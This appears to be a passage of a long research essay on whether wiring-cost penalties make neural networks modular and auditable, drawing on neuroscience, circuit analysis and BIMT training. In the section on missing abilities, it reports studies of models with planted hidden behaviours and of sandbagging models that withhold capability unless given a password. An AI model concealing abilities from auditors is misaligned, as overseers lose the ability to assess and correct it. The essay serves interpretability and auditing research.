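# Can wiring-cost penalties make neural networks auditable without hiding capability?

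## What a wiring-cost penalty is and what an auditor needs

A wiring-cost penalty penalises an artificial neural network for its connections during training, and penalises long connections more than short ones. The idea comes from neuroscience. Longer nerve fibres use more energy, take up more room and delay signals more, so brains benefit from keeping most of their connections short. Brains are also modular, meaning that they divide into parts with many connections inside them and fewer between them. Some researchers suspect that wiring costs explain this modularity. They hope that an artificial network under the same pressure will also divide into parts, which a person could then inspect.

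Engineers choose a neural network's data and general layout, but training determines what happens inside, and the result is usually unreadable. This is why people want to check these networks. An auditor, meaning anyone whose job is to establish what a network can and will do, mostly has to judge it from outside, by trying inputs and observing the outputs.

### Weights, loss and the price of a wire

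A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. A connection is stronger the further its weight is from zero in either direction, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection.

Training starts from random weights. It needs a training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, and it changes the weights in many small steps so that this number falls. A penalty, or regularizer, is a second term in the sum. Training then has to lower the errors and the penalty together, and will accept slightly more error where that saves enough penalty. For a wiring-cost penalty the sum is

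$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{\text{connections}} \text{length} \times |\text{weight}|$$

where λ sets how much wiring matters compared with accuracy. A weight of 0.5 between units four steps apart costs 2, and the same weight between neighbours one step apart costs 0.5. An ordinary network has no physical layout, so the designer first has to give every unit a position. If all lengths count as equal, the formula shrinks to the L1 penalty, a standard charge on the absolute size of every weight. That makes L1 the natural baseline: whatever it achieves alone is no credit to the pricing of distance. The best-known version for networks trained in the modern way is brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built from a length-scaled L1 penalty and occasional swaps of neuron positions.

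### Nodes, circuits and ablation

An auditor can describe parts of a network using terms from graph theory. A node is a single unit or channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A circuit is a small set of nodes and edges that is thought to carry out one behaviour. This use of "circuit" became common after *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) traced how an image classifier builds a circle detector from curve detectors, and a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Some researchers use coarser nodes, such as a whole block containing thousands of neurons, so a circuit's size means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

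Researchers test whether a circuit matters by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network and seeing what breaks. Zero ablation sets a node's activation to zero; mean ablation fixes it at its average over many inputs. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails when the circuit itself is ablated. Ablating any large part of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity by comparing the harm from ablating the circuit with the harm from ablating a random set of nodes outside it, equal in number and of the same kind. They also look for consistency, where different examples of a task yield mostly the same nodes, and specificity, where the circuit for one task differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Specificity matters because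 a part that every task needs would pass the necessity test each time but explain very little about any one task.

The choice of replacement value affects how important a component appears. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that overwriting an activation can do damage. It deletes the information the node carried about the input, and it can also "spoof" the later parts of the network by feeding them a value that is misleading or that they did not receive in training. Zero could be such a value for a node that normally sits near 3. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least harm, since any extra harm from another constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model (a network that predicts the next piece of text), in a task where it has to work out which of two people received something.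 For the median component, the harm under the best constant was 11.1% of the harm under zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm under mean ablation, so most of the importance measured by those two methods was an artefact of the replacement value.

An auditor needs to know more than whether an explanation passes such tests. Suppose a network decides whether a number is even by looking at the last digit, and someone explains it as a lookup table of even numbers. The explanation gives the right answer for every number in the table but is wrong about how the network works. A faithful circuit gives the same answers as the whole network on a test set and also works the same way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) say that an explanation can't support safety guarantees without a procedure for checking that it is faithful. Jacob Drori's 2026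 study, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, raises the possibility that a circuit can be easy to understand and still fail this check.

### When one neuron holds two features

Circuits are hard to read because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each stands for more than one thing. In the same image classifier, Olah's team found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no subtle property that the three share. They observe that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time.

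A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has units. For example, suppose one neuron stores two features, A and B, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent. A feeds the neuron with a weight of +1 and B with a weight of −1. In the next layer, one unit reads the neuron with a weight of +1 to recover A, and another reads it with a weight of −1 to recover B. Both units turn negative sums into zero. When only A is present, the neuron's value is 1, so the A unit outputs 1 and the B unit outputs 0. When only B is present, the neuron's value is −1 and the outputs swap. The features are lost only when both are present, because they cancel and both units output 0, just as they do when neither is present.

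That error is real but may be rare. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, the two coincide once in ten thousand inputs. A neuron reserved for A would miss B a hundred times as often. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that training produced this arrangement on its own. They gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs like A and B, and at 90% it stored all five.

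An auditor would see the shared neuron as one dot in a diagram. The inputs that activate it strongly all contain A, so the label "A detector" would accurately describe only half of what it does.

### What an auditor wants to know

An auditor needs three things from an account of a network.

An auditor's most basic need is to be able to name what the network can do. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours planted in them, illustrates how hard this is when models haven't been trained to be readable. An AI agent tries to identify each model's planted behaviour, which the models have been trained not to confess and rarely admit to. Averaged over the auditing tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Tools that read the models' internal activations did worse than the best tools that used only outputs.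 Results like these are part of the appeal of training networks to be readable.

An auditor also needs to predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. Gao's team did this with a small language model that was trained on Python code and had most of its weights set to exactly zero. They had worked out that the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. They could not have predicted this from past test scores. Leo Gao, the lead author, argues more generally in a personal essay, *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, that someone who knows why a safety method works may get some warning before it fails.

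Last, an auditor needs grounds to say that the account leaves out nothing important. Finding more circuits does not provide them. Elhage and colleagues say that a way to list every feature in the network would, because one could then state that it contains no circuits of a certain type, such as circuits for deliberate deception. They add that the account would also have to hold on inputs unlike the training data. Present explanations fall short of this. Even for the curve detectors, among the most closely studied neurons, Olah's team mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. An explanation's coverage is the share of a network's working parts that it accounts for, and it is unclear how much a given coverage should reassure an auditor. Elhage's team leave open how well one understands a model when some percentage of its neurons makes sense and the rest do not. A commenter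 on Gao's essay argues that answering even one question about a network perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would overturn the answer, which means accounting for the whole network.

A clear picture meets none of these needs. Liu's team present being able to see the modules "with the naked eye" as a strength of their method, and it surely helps for a first look. But their diagrams draw every weight as a line whose thickness follows its size, and the team explain that the networks appear sparse because the eye cannot pick out the thinnest lines. The weights those lines represent are still part of the computation, and an auditor needs ablation to find out whether they matter.

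Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that pruning can make a network's graph tidier without making its computation simpler. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights and retrained it to recover accuracy. A score for how cleanly the weights split into groups, relative to shuffled weights, rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% deleted and to 1.03 with 90% deleted. Zhang then extracted the circuit, or set of nodes, behind the model's decision about each of 100 kinds of image. These circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original network and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned ones. The result shows that a cleaner split in the weights doesn't guarantee a simpler computation. It doesn't settle what a wiring-cost penalty would do, because pruning after training ignores distance.

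### Three ways for an ability to go missing

Suppose a language model can translate French. Its makers train a second model with a wiring-cost penalty, and an auditor extracts the second model's circuits and finds none related to French. There are three possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

The penalty may have removed the network's ability to use French. In that case, the connections French needed added more to the penalty than they took off the error, so training removed them, and no input will make the network use French. The auditor's account is then correct, and the lost ability should be counted as a drawback of making the network readable.

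The ability may instead have moved. The model still translates, but through many weights too small to appear in the diagram, or through shared neurons labeled as doing something else. This is relocation, in which computation under a penalty shifts into a form or place that the penalty or the auditor's method does not count. It can happen without any intent to hide the ability. Training lowers the total loss in whatever way is easiest, which may happen to move computation where the auditor does not look. A request for a French translation would expose the ability at once, but someone has to think of making it.

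In the remaining case, the model conceals the ability because training rewarded outputs or internal states that got past an auditor. The obvious request may also fail here. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models like this, which sandbag, meaning they conceal their true capabilities in a test. One team built models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password, which let the team show that the ability was present but withheld. A second team, without the password, had to tell these models from harmless ones. In the first phase it misclassified all but one model, despite reading transcripts, trying to coax out better performance and probing the activations for signs of deception.

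A hidden capability is something the network can do that the auditor's account leaves out. This includes relocated and concealed abilities, but not removed ones. The circuit diagram may look identical in all three cases, which would make them hard for the auditor to tell apart.

### The argument for trusting the circuits

The hope behind wiring-cost penalties can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

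1. Brains pay for their wiring and are modular as a result.
2. The same price makes artificial networks modular.
3. Structurally separate modules do separate jobs.
4. The circuits that an auditor extracts are the ones the network uses.
5. Nothing important happens outside those circuits.

Therefore the auditor can trust the circuits.

The first two premises follow a conjecture by Liu and colleagues. They note that in an ordinary artificial network, neurons within a layer can be rearranged along with their connections without changing the loss or the usual penalties, so nothing favours placing neurons that work together near each other. Brains lack that freedom because longer connections use more resources. Penalising connection length during training removes it from artificial networks too.

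Premise 3 links wiring to function, and the two need separate measurements. Structural modularity is how far the connections divide the units into groups with few links between them. Functional specialization is how far different groups of units do different jobs. Premise 4 requires faithful circuits, which an auditor needs to name abilities correctly and predict behaviour on new inputs. Premise 5 requires coverage, and the claim that no hidden capability remains depends on it.

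Premise 1 supports premise 2 only by analogy, because a penalty could make artificial networks modular even if brains became modular for some other reason. Premises 4 and 5, if true of a network, would justify trust in its circuits no matter how it was trained. The first three premises give a reason to expect that a wiring-cost penalty will help an auditor reach that justified trust.

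## How far brains save on wiring, and whether that makes them readable

Premise 1 claims that brains save on wiring and that they are modular because of it. The first claim is more than a century old. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist whose drawings of stained tissue showed how neurons branch, believed that a few rules of economy lay behind their apparent disorder. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (Budd and Kisvárday, 2012) lists three things he thought neurons conserve: cellular material, the time a signal takes to arrive, and space in the brain. Saving one often means using more of another, and most of the later research concerns that trade-off.

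### What a nerve fibre costs

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Vértes and Bullmore (2014), in *Annual Research Review*. Long fibres run together in white matter, which fills about half of the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter, where the cell bodies are. According to *Making BREAD*, a survey of what AI could borrow from biology, this is because long insulated fibres have few ion channels, the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves a neuron. Long fibres may therefore account for a larger share of the brain's volume than of its energy use.

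Delay depends on a fibre's thickness as well as its length. Signals travel faster in thick fibres because current meets less resistance. In local circuits, delay is smallest at an intermediate thickness, according to the model in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*. Thinner fibres would save space but increase delay. Thicker fibres would also increase delay, because they take up more space, which pushes neurons apart and lengthens the routes between them.

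Minimising wire length also conflicts with minimising delay. Budd and Kisvárday illustrate this with a fibre that has to reach 80 scattered points from a single root. Running a branch from each point to a near neighbour uses the least wire, but signals then take a winding route to the far points. A separate straight fibre to every point gives the shortest routes but uses far more wire. Between these extremes, a little extra wire shortens the routes a lot. Budd, Kovács and colleagues found a compromise of this kind when they reconstructed single axons (neurons' outgoing fibres) from the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet (*Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation*, 2010).

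The penalty used on artificial networks directly covers only one of Cajal's three savings, material, which it measures as connection length times strength. The formula has no term for delay.

### Moving the parts and keeping the wires

Researchers usually test how well brains save on wiring by looking at component placement. They keep the connections fixed, rearrange the parts, and check whether the total length of wire could be shorter. Engineers face the same problem when they lay out a computer chip.

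*Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout* (Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues, 2002) gives a small example of how the order of parts changes the total wire length. Three parts sit in a row beside a fixed terminal, one step apart. Parts 1 and 2 each connect to the terminal, and part 2 also connects to part 3. In the order 1, 2, 3, the wires have lengths 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 4. In the order 2, 3, 1, part 1 needs a wire of length 3 and the other two wires have length 1, for a total of 5. The remaining orders all need at least 5, so the order 1, 2, 3 uses the least wire.

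The best-known result of this kind concerns *C. elegans*, a roundworm with some 300 neurons, whose connections biologists have mapped almost completely. The neurons cluster in 11 groups, called ganglia, arranged between head and tail. Eleven ganglia can be placed in 39,916,800 orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. Cherniak's group calculated how much wire about a thousand connections would need in each order, and found that no order needed less than the worm's own.

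The cortex was harder to test because nobody had good figures for the lengths of its fibres. Cherniak and colleagues instead counted the pairs of connected areas that don't touch each other. For 17 visual areas in the macaque monkey, fewer than one in a million alternative layouts scored better than the real one. For 39 sensory areas in the cat, they ran three searches of 100 billion random layouts each and found none better. But their genetic algorithm, a program that keeps the best layouts it has found and varies them, quickly found better ones.

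A layout can use less wiring than 100 billion random layouts and still leave room for improvement, because nearly all random layouts are very inefficient.

Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, searched directly for layouts with shorter wiring, using more detailed maps. These gave the positions of 95 areas of macaque cortex with 2,402 connections, and of 277 individual worm neurons with 2,105 connections. Their program repeatedly exchanged the positions of three areas or neurons. Early on it accepted some exchanges that lengthened the wiring, to avoid getting stuck, and later it increasingly favoured those that shortened it. Total length fell by 32% in the macaque and by 48% in the worm. When they shuffled the macaque's areas at random, every layout they sampled needed at least 14% more wire than the real one. But 29% of all possible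 exchanges of two areas saved wire.

The two worm results are compatible. Cherniak's group moved whole ganglia and left the neurons inside them alone, while Kaiser and Hilgetag moved single neurons, which gave them many more ways to reduce wiring. In the cortex, the result also depends on how much of it is included. Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed that 11 areas at the front of the macaque's brain, which earlier researchers had studied, are optimally placed relative to one another. They could reduce wiring by 10% with 18 frontal areas and by 32% with the whole cortex. Long connections mostly run between distant regions, so a study of one region leaves most of them out.

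How much waste these figures represent depends on which exchanges are realistic. A visual area of about 1,200 square millimetres cannot simply swap places with one of 50. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed exchanges only between areas within 5% of each other in size, the saving in the macaque fell to 12.5%. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, ran the same test on scans of 280 young adults, dividing each brain into 82 regions. Free exchanges saved 21.6% on average, and exchanges between regions of similar volume saved 3.4%. Some saving was possible in every person. But the restriction rules out most exchanges (it allowed only 4% of them in the macaque), so a small saving under it is weak evidence that the layout is close to the best.

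A similar objection applies to the worm, since a neuron that senses touch at the nose has reason to be near the nose. Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, therefore kept sensory and motor neurons in place and looked for the best positions only for the neurons that connect them. Kaiser and Hilgetag had anticipated part of this objection, replying that connections onto muscles make up less than 6% of the worm's total and that better data on sensory and motor wiring would be unlikely to reduce the possible saving from nearly half to zero. That seems right, but the possible saving could still be well below half.

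### Keeping the parts and choosing the wires

Component placement is not quite the test that premise 1 needs. It asks where the parts should go, given their connections. A wiring-cost penalty works the other way round: the units have positions, and training decides which connections are worth their price. (BIMT's swaps of neuron positions are a form of component placement, but they come on top of the penalty.)

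Raj and Chen (2011), in *The Wiring Economy Principle*, ran both kinds of test on brain scans of 14 people. In the placement test, they scattered the brain's regions at random over a sphere, then moved them to shorten the wiring. The regions ended up with roughly the same neighbours as in a real brain. When they rewired 5% of the connections at random before running the test, the result no longer looked like a brain.

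Raj and Chen then kept the regions in place and varied the connections. The real brain used less wire than almost any random network with the same connection strengths. A search program found networks that used even less, but mainly by redirecting the links between the two hemispheres, which made routes longer and in some cases cut the network in two. Raj and Chen conclude that a brain's connections come first and that saving wire then determines where its regions sit. If so, saving wire explains a brain's layout better than it explains the connections, which are the subject of premise 1.

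In their most extreme test, Kaiser and Hilgetag examined what saving wire alone would produce. They left every part in place, removed all the connections, and put back the same number over the shortest available distances while keeping the network in one piece. This saved up to 90% of the wire. It also made the network more clustered. The chance that two parts connected to the same third part were also connected to each other rose from 64% to 77% in the macaque, and from 17% to 43% in the worm.

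The drawback was that path length, the average number of connections a signal must cross to get from one part to another, rose considerably. The macaque has direct connections from the back of the brain to the front, but in the rewired version a signal had to pass through several areas on the way. Each extra step adds delay and noise, and a single synapse (where one neuron passes a signal to another) fails to transmit between 50% and 90% of the time. On a scale from the shortest possible paths to the longest, the real networks lie close to the shortest, while on the matching scale for wire they lie near the middle.

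Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs*, turned this into a model. They kept the positions of 103 macaque areas and 276 worm neurons and the number of connections in each network, and had a program choose the connections that minimise

$$\alpha \times \text{wire length} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{path length}$$

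with both lengths scaled to be comparable. At α = 1 only wire counts. Almost every connection is then short and there are no hubs, meaning parts with far more connections than the rest. At α = 0 only path length counts. The worm's network then gets a single hub joined to every other neuron, with the remaining connections apparently random, while the macaque's, which has more connections for its size, looks random throughout. Only when both terms had weight did the program produce networks with modules and several hubs together, as in real brains, and some of the hubs fell close to the real ones.

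Modules, unlike hubs, did not depend on the compromise, since some clustering also appeared at α = 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the clustered positions of the neurons themselves. The worm's neurons crowd together in the head and tail, so a rule that favours short connections produces a group in each. This is good evidence that penalising length can produce modules, but the modules partly reflect neuron positions that were fixed in the model.

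Chen and colleagues also placed 200 parts at equal distances around a circle. When the only goal was to minimise wire, each part connected only to its nearest neighbours. The resulting ring has no natural place to divide it, because every part is connected in the same way. Vértes and Bullmore point out that lattice-like networks score high on modularity, so the ring would too, and someone who saw only the score might wrongly expect separate groups of parts.

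*Features of spatial and functional segregation and integration of the primate connectome* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2017) later measured how much of the real wiring this compromise explains. The study gave each macaque area its real number of incoming and outgoing connections and again let a program decide where they should go. Minimising wire alone reproduced 61% of the real connections, minimising path length alone 45%, and the best mixture 67%. Wire is clearly the stronger influence, and adding path length helps mainly with the long connections. The third that the model still gets wrong are mostly long connections that it replaced with short ones, so real brains have more long wiring than even a compromise between wire and path length would call for.

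Some other factor must also shape the wiring, and one candidate is similarity of tissue. In *An architectonic type principle integrates macroscopic cortico-cortical connections with intrinsic cortical circuits*, Hilgetag, Beul and colleagues (2019) report that areas with a similar density of neurons are more likely to connect. In the macaque, this similarity predicted connections more consistently than distance did, although the two together predicted best. Nearby areas also tend to be alike, so some of the apparent saving on wiring could be a by-product of how the cortex grows.

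There is direct evidence that wiring cost alone does not explain the worm's modules. Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha (2010), in *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, divided its neurons into groups with as many internal connections as possible, compared with chance. They found six modules with a score of 0.49, against an average of 0.26 for networks with shuffled connections, so the worm's network is modular. Dividing it by ganglia, which are groups of physical neighbours, scored only 0.20. Neurons in the same module do tend to lie near each other, but the modules overlap so much along the body that 7 of the 15 pairs of modules showed no significant separation. Pan and colleagues conclude that wiring cost and path length together cannot account for the modules, and neither can the neurons' shared ancestry in the embryo. They suspect that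 the need to turn sensation into movement also shapes the connections.

Premise 1 therefore holds in part. Brains keep most connections short, and short connections encourage clusters. The claim that wiring costs make brains modular is stronger, and the worm, whose wiring is the best known, supports it least. The studies that support a compromise share some authors. Hilgetag is an author of four of them, and Kaiser co-wrote the human one. Raj and Chen's group and Pan's group separately reached compatible conclusions.

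### Can anyone read a brain from its wiring?

Suppose that wiring costs did explain the modules. An auditor would still want to know whether the modules reveal what a brain does.

Brain modules match functions to some extent. In the cortex, the areas that handle vision mostly connect to each other and lie together, as do the areas that handle hearing. In the worm, Pan and colleagues could identify neurons critical to its behaviour solely from how they connect within and between modules. Vértes and Bullmore also mention a small set of highly connected worm neurons that link closely to one another, which are command neurons that matter for coordinated movement. Wiring diagrams can therefore help researchers decide where to look.

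It is much less clear that each module has one job. None of Pan's six worm modules consists of a single type of neuron, though motor neurons dominate one of them. Sensory neurons, motor neurons and the neurons between them are grouped together, which rules out a simple division into input and output modules. This mixing makes sense if a module handles a whole behaviour from stimulus to response. The number of modules also depends on the method, since a different algorithm found three coarser modules that overlap substantially with the six. An auditor who got both results would have to decide how finely to divide the network before naming any modules.

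The long connections are a bigger obstacle to readability. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that the long connections their model could not explain are concentrated in a few areas. These areas connect densely with each other and span several functions, and they seem to matter both for keeping functions apart and for combining them. Most of them are not hubs, so a reader who looked for important areas by counting connections would miss them. Vértes and Bullmore add that planning, problem solving and working memory do not belong to any one region, and are thought to arise from interactions between groups of cells that may be far apart. An auditor of an AI system would most want to find abilities like these. If artificial networks resemble brains in this respect, examining modules one at a time is a poor way to look for them.

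A wiring diagram also leaves things out. Budd and Kisvárday warn that a map which ignores the direction of connections will show routes that signals cannot take, and that drawing a bundle of fibres as one line hides how the fibres spread out at the far end. Even a complete list of synapses would miss some signalling, because neurons also release substances such as neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on cells that share no synapse with the neuron that released them.

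A chart of connections also omits timing. Hayward's group simulated the activity of their 280 brains by treating each region as an oscillator that its neighbours pull towards synchrony. They then moved the regions into the wire-saving layout while keeping the same connections. In the real layout, synchrony rises and falls over time, which many neuroscientists think helps the brain switch between tasks. In the wire-saving layout, this variation was about 20% lower on average, and it was lower in 78% of people. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to readjust signal speed and coupling strength to keep the average synchrony similar. Still, the simulated activity differed even though a chart of connections would look identical for both layouts.

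Budd and Kisvárday think that mapping the cortex's connections will not by itself explain how the cortex works. The evidence on wiring economy does not contradict this view. Economy makes connections shorter on average, but a short connection is no easier to interpret than a long one.

### What carries over to artificial networks

Several of these difficulties disappear in an artificial network. In an ordinary layered network, no chemical signals travel outside the connections, and signals take no longer to cross a long connection than a short one, because length exists only as a number in the training loss. The auditor also has the exact value and direction of every weight, and can use them to compute the activation of every unit for any input. Missing data therefore can't explain why an artificial network is unreadable. A more likely reason is that the same units do several jobs.

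The two kinds of cost also differ. In a computer, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, by one estimate in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. But the distances in a wiring-cost penalty need not correspond to any distance on a chip, because the designer chooses where the units go. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this choice matters a good deal. Units placed in clumps may form modules that follow the clumps, while evenly spaced units may form a band with no clear borders.

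Path length has no exact counterpart in artificial networks either. In a simple layered network every signal crosses the same number of layers, so long connections save no steps, and only the prediction loss keeps the wiring penalty from removing them. A penalised network should therefore keep some long connections, the ones that cross between modules, wherever a task needs distant information, much as brains do.

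Studying brains can't show whether wiring costs cause modules to form, because researchers can't raise a macaque whose brain develops without those costs. Simulated evolution and ordinary training allow this comparison because researchers can develop the same network twice, with and without a wiring-cost penalty.

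## How a penalty on connection length works

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, ran this comparison with simulated evolution. Their networks took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained an "object", meaning a pattern from a fixed list. A network can solve this problem by checking each half separately and then combining the two results, or by mixing all eight pixels from the start.

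### Evolving networks that pay for connections

Each run started with a population of 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations. In every generation, the program copied the better networks and randomly changed their connections. In one set of 50 runs, it selected networks only for their share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. In another 50 runs, it also selected for lower wiring cost, but only a quarter of the time, because Clune's team assumed that selection acts more strongly on performance than on wiring cost.

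The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, so one connection of length 2 added as much as four of length 1. A connection's strength did not affect the penalty. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the program placed the other neurons where they minimized the total penalty.

Networks with a penalty on connections had a median modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for networks without one. Clune and colleagues divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest score. The left and right pixels fell into different groups in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the runs without it. The median network with the penalty answered every image correctly, compared with 98% for the median network without it, perhaps because a network with fewer connections has fewer values to get right.

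A further search for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity explains why selecting for performance alone did not produce modules. It found perfect networks at almost every combination, including high-cost networks with no clear modules, so selection did not push networks away from those designs until connections had a cost. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, lower cost went with higher modularity.

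It is less clear that penalizing length in particular raised modularity, since modularity also rose when the penalty was on the number of connections. It rose even on a task that had no natural parts and required information from all the pixels together, though less than on the original task, so a higher modularity score doesn't show that the modules match parts of the problem.

In *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria also evolved modules without using lengths or positions. The networks learned to identify a pattern and report where it appeared. When every connection was allowed, the networks that learned fastest used all their middle neurons for both tasks. As Bullinaria reduced the fraction of connections allowed, the number of shared neurons fell, and it was close to zero when half or fewer of the connections were allowed.

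A preference for short connections can have effects of its own. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) simulated learning systems with this preference. The systems tended to divide tasks into subtasks, and their internal representations came to depend on location. But a penalty on length also makes connections scarce, and scarcity alone can produce modules, so the comparison with L1 matters.

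### The BIMT formula

Modern networks learn in small steps, by gradient descent, and BIMT adapts the connection cost to this kind of training.

Liu and colleagues first give each neuron a position. The neurons in a layer sit in an evenly spaced row of width A, and neighbouring rows lie a distance y\* apart. The length of a connection is the sideways distance plus the distance between the rows:

$$d = A\Delta + y_*$$

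Δ is the horizontal distance between the two neurons as a fraction of the layer's width. Without y\*, a connection to the neuron directly opposite would incur no penalty.

The training loss then becomes

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda\left(\sum_{\text{weights}} d\,|w| + \sum_{\text{biases}} y_*\,|b|\right)$$

A bias b is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum. It connects to nothing, so BIMT penalizes it as if it were a connection of the shortest possible length.

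In their experiments on fitting formulas, Liu's team set A to 2 and y\* to 0.1. A weight of 0.5 between neurons directly opposite each other (Δ = 0) has length 0.1 and adds 0.05 to the penalty. The same weight across most of the layer (Δ = 0.8) has length 1.7 and adds 0.85, 17 times as much.

These penalties determine which connections survive. Strengthening a weight by a small amount adds λd times that amount to the total loss, however large the weight already is. A connection can therefore grow from zero only if its growth lowers the prediction loss at a rate greater than λd. With λ at 0.01, that threshold is 0.001 for the short connection and 0.017 for the long one, so long connections can survive but must reduce the prediction loss more.

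Only the ratio of A to y\* affects how strongly BIMT favours short connections, because doubling both has the same effect as doubling λ. For larger tasks, including image classification, Liu's team kept A at 2 but raised y\* to 0.5. The penalties on the two connections in the example are then 0.25 and 1.05, a ratio of only 4.2. The penalty on the larger networks was therefore closer to plain L1.

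Setting A to 0 makes every length equal to y\*, so the penalty becomes plain L1. A researcher can therefore test the effect of distance by training the same network with A at 0 and at 2 and comparing the results.

### Why neurons swap places

Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes or its L1 penalty. Because of this permutation symmetry, a layer of 32 neurons has more than 10³⁵ equivalent orders.

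In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study neuron reordering and other weight changes that leave a network's function intact, such as duplicating a neuron and dividing its output between the copies. They show that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their internal activity patterns are almost uncorrelated. Reordering is the mildest of these changes because it only moves the same activations to different places.

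A penalty on length breaks permutation symmetry, because some orders of the neurons have a lower penalty than others. Suppose a neuron at the far left is connected to an input at the far right, and a neuron at the far right is connected to an input at the far left. If A is 2, y\* is 0.1 and both weights are 1, each connection has a length of about 2.1, and the pair adds about 4.2 to the penalty. If the neurons swap places, each connection has a length of 0.1, and the pair adds 0.2.

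This improvement would be hard for gradient descent to find, because it changes weights but can't move neurons. Each neuron would have to take over the other's weights gradually. If both changed at the same steady rate, they would have identical weights halfway through, when the network needs two different neurons. Its predictions would get worse before the wiring penalty fell. There may be other routes, for example through spare neurons, but gradient descent may not find them. Liu and colleagues report that without swaps, training can get stuck with long connections still in place.

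BIMT therefore pauses training at intervals, every 200 steps in the experiments by Liu's team, to swap neurons directly. It scores each neuron by adding up the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, and selects the few with the highest scores in each layer. For each of these, it calculates how swapping it with every other neuron in the layer would change the wiring cost, then makes the swap that lowers that cost the most, if any does. It searches this way because trying every possible order would take far too long. Inputs and outputs can usually be swapped too, though Liu's team kept image pixels in place.

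A swap doesn't immediately change what the network computes, but it changes how heavily each weight is penalized when training resumes. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) used a similar method on networks that navigate small grid worlds. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, they explain that swapping lets a network keep its most useful weights with a smaller penalty.

Swaps can also make a network look tidier without changing how it works. Liu's team tried them with a plain L1 penalty and found the resulting diagrams reasonably easy to read. But an L1 penalty ignores position, so in principle those swaps could only rearrange the drawing and leave every connection intact. A modularity score also ignores position, so it would not change. Someone could apply this rearrangement to any finished network.

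Positions can also be learned instead of chosen by swapping, as in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025). As the penalty grew stronger, modularity rose steadily in that paper's networks with a distance cost, but it seemed to peak at a weaker penalty in those without one.

### What the price discourages

The formula also affects how a network divides work among its neurons. The effect is easiest to calculate for ReLU neurons, which pass on positive sums unchanged and replace negative sums with zero.

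Suppose a signal enters such a neuron through a weight a and leaves through a weight c, both positive. When the neuron is active, the signal's effect on the next layer is P = a × c. Different pairs of weights can have the same effect. Weights of 4 and 1 give an effect of 4, and so do weights of 2 and 2, but an L1 penalty charges 5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The cheapest choice is always to make the weights equal, at √P each, so one path of effect P costs at least

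$$2\sqrt{P}$$

Now suppose that n identical neurons share the work. Each has an effect of P/n and costs at least 2√(P/n), so together they cost

$$n \times 2\sqrt{P/n} = 2\sqrt{nP}$$

For an effect of 4, one neuron costs 4 and four copies cost 8. An L1 penalty therefore discourages duplication.

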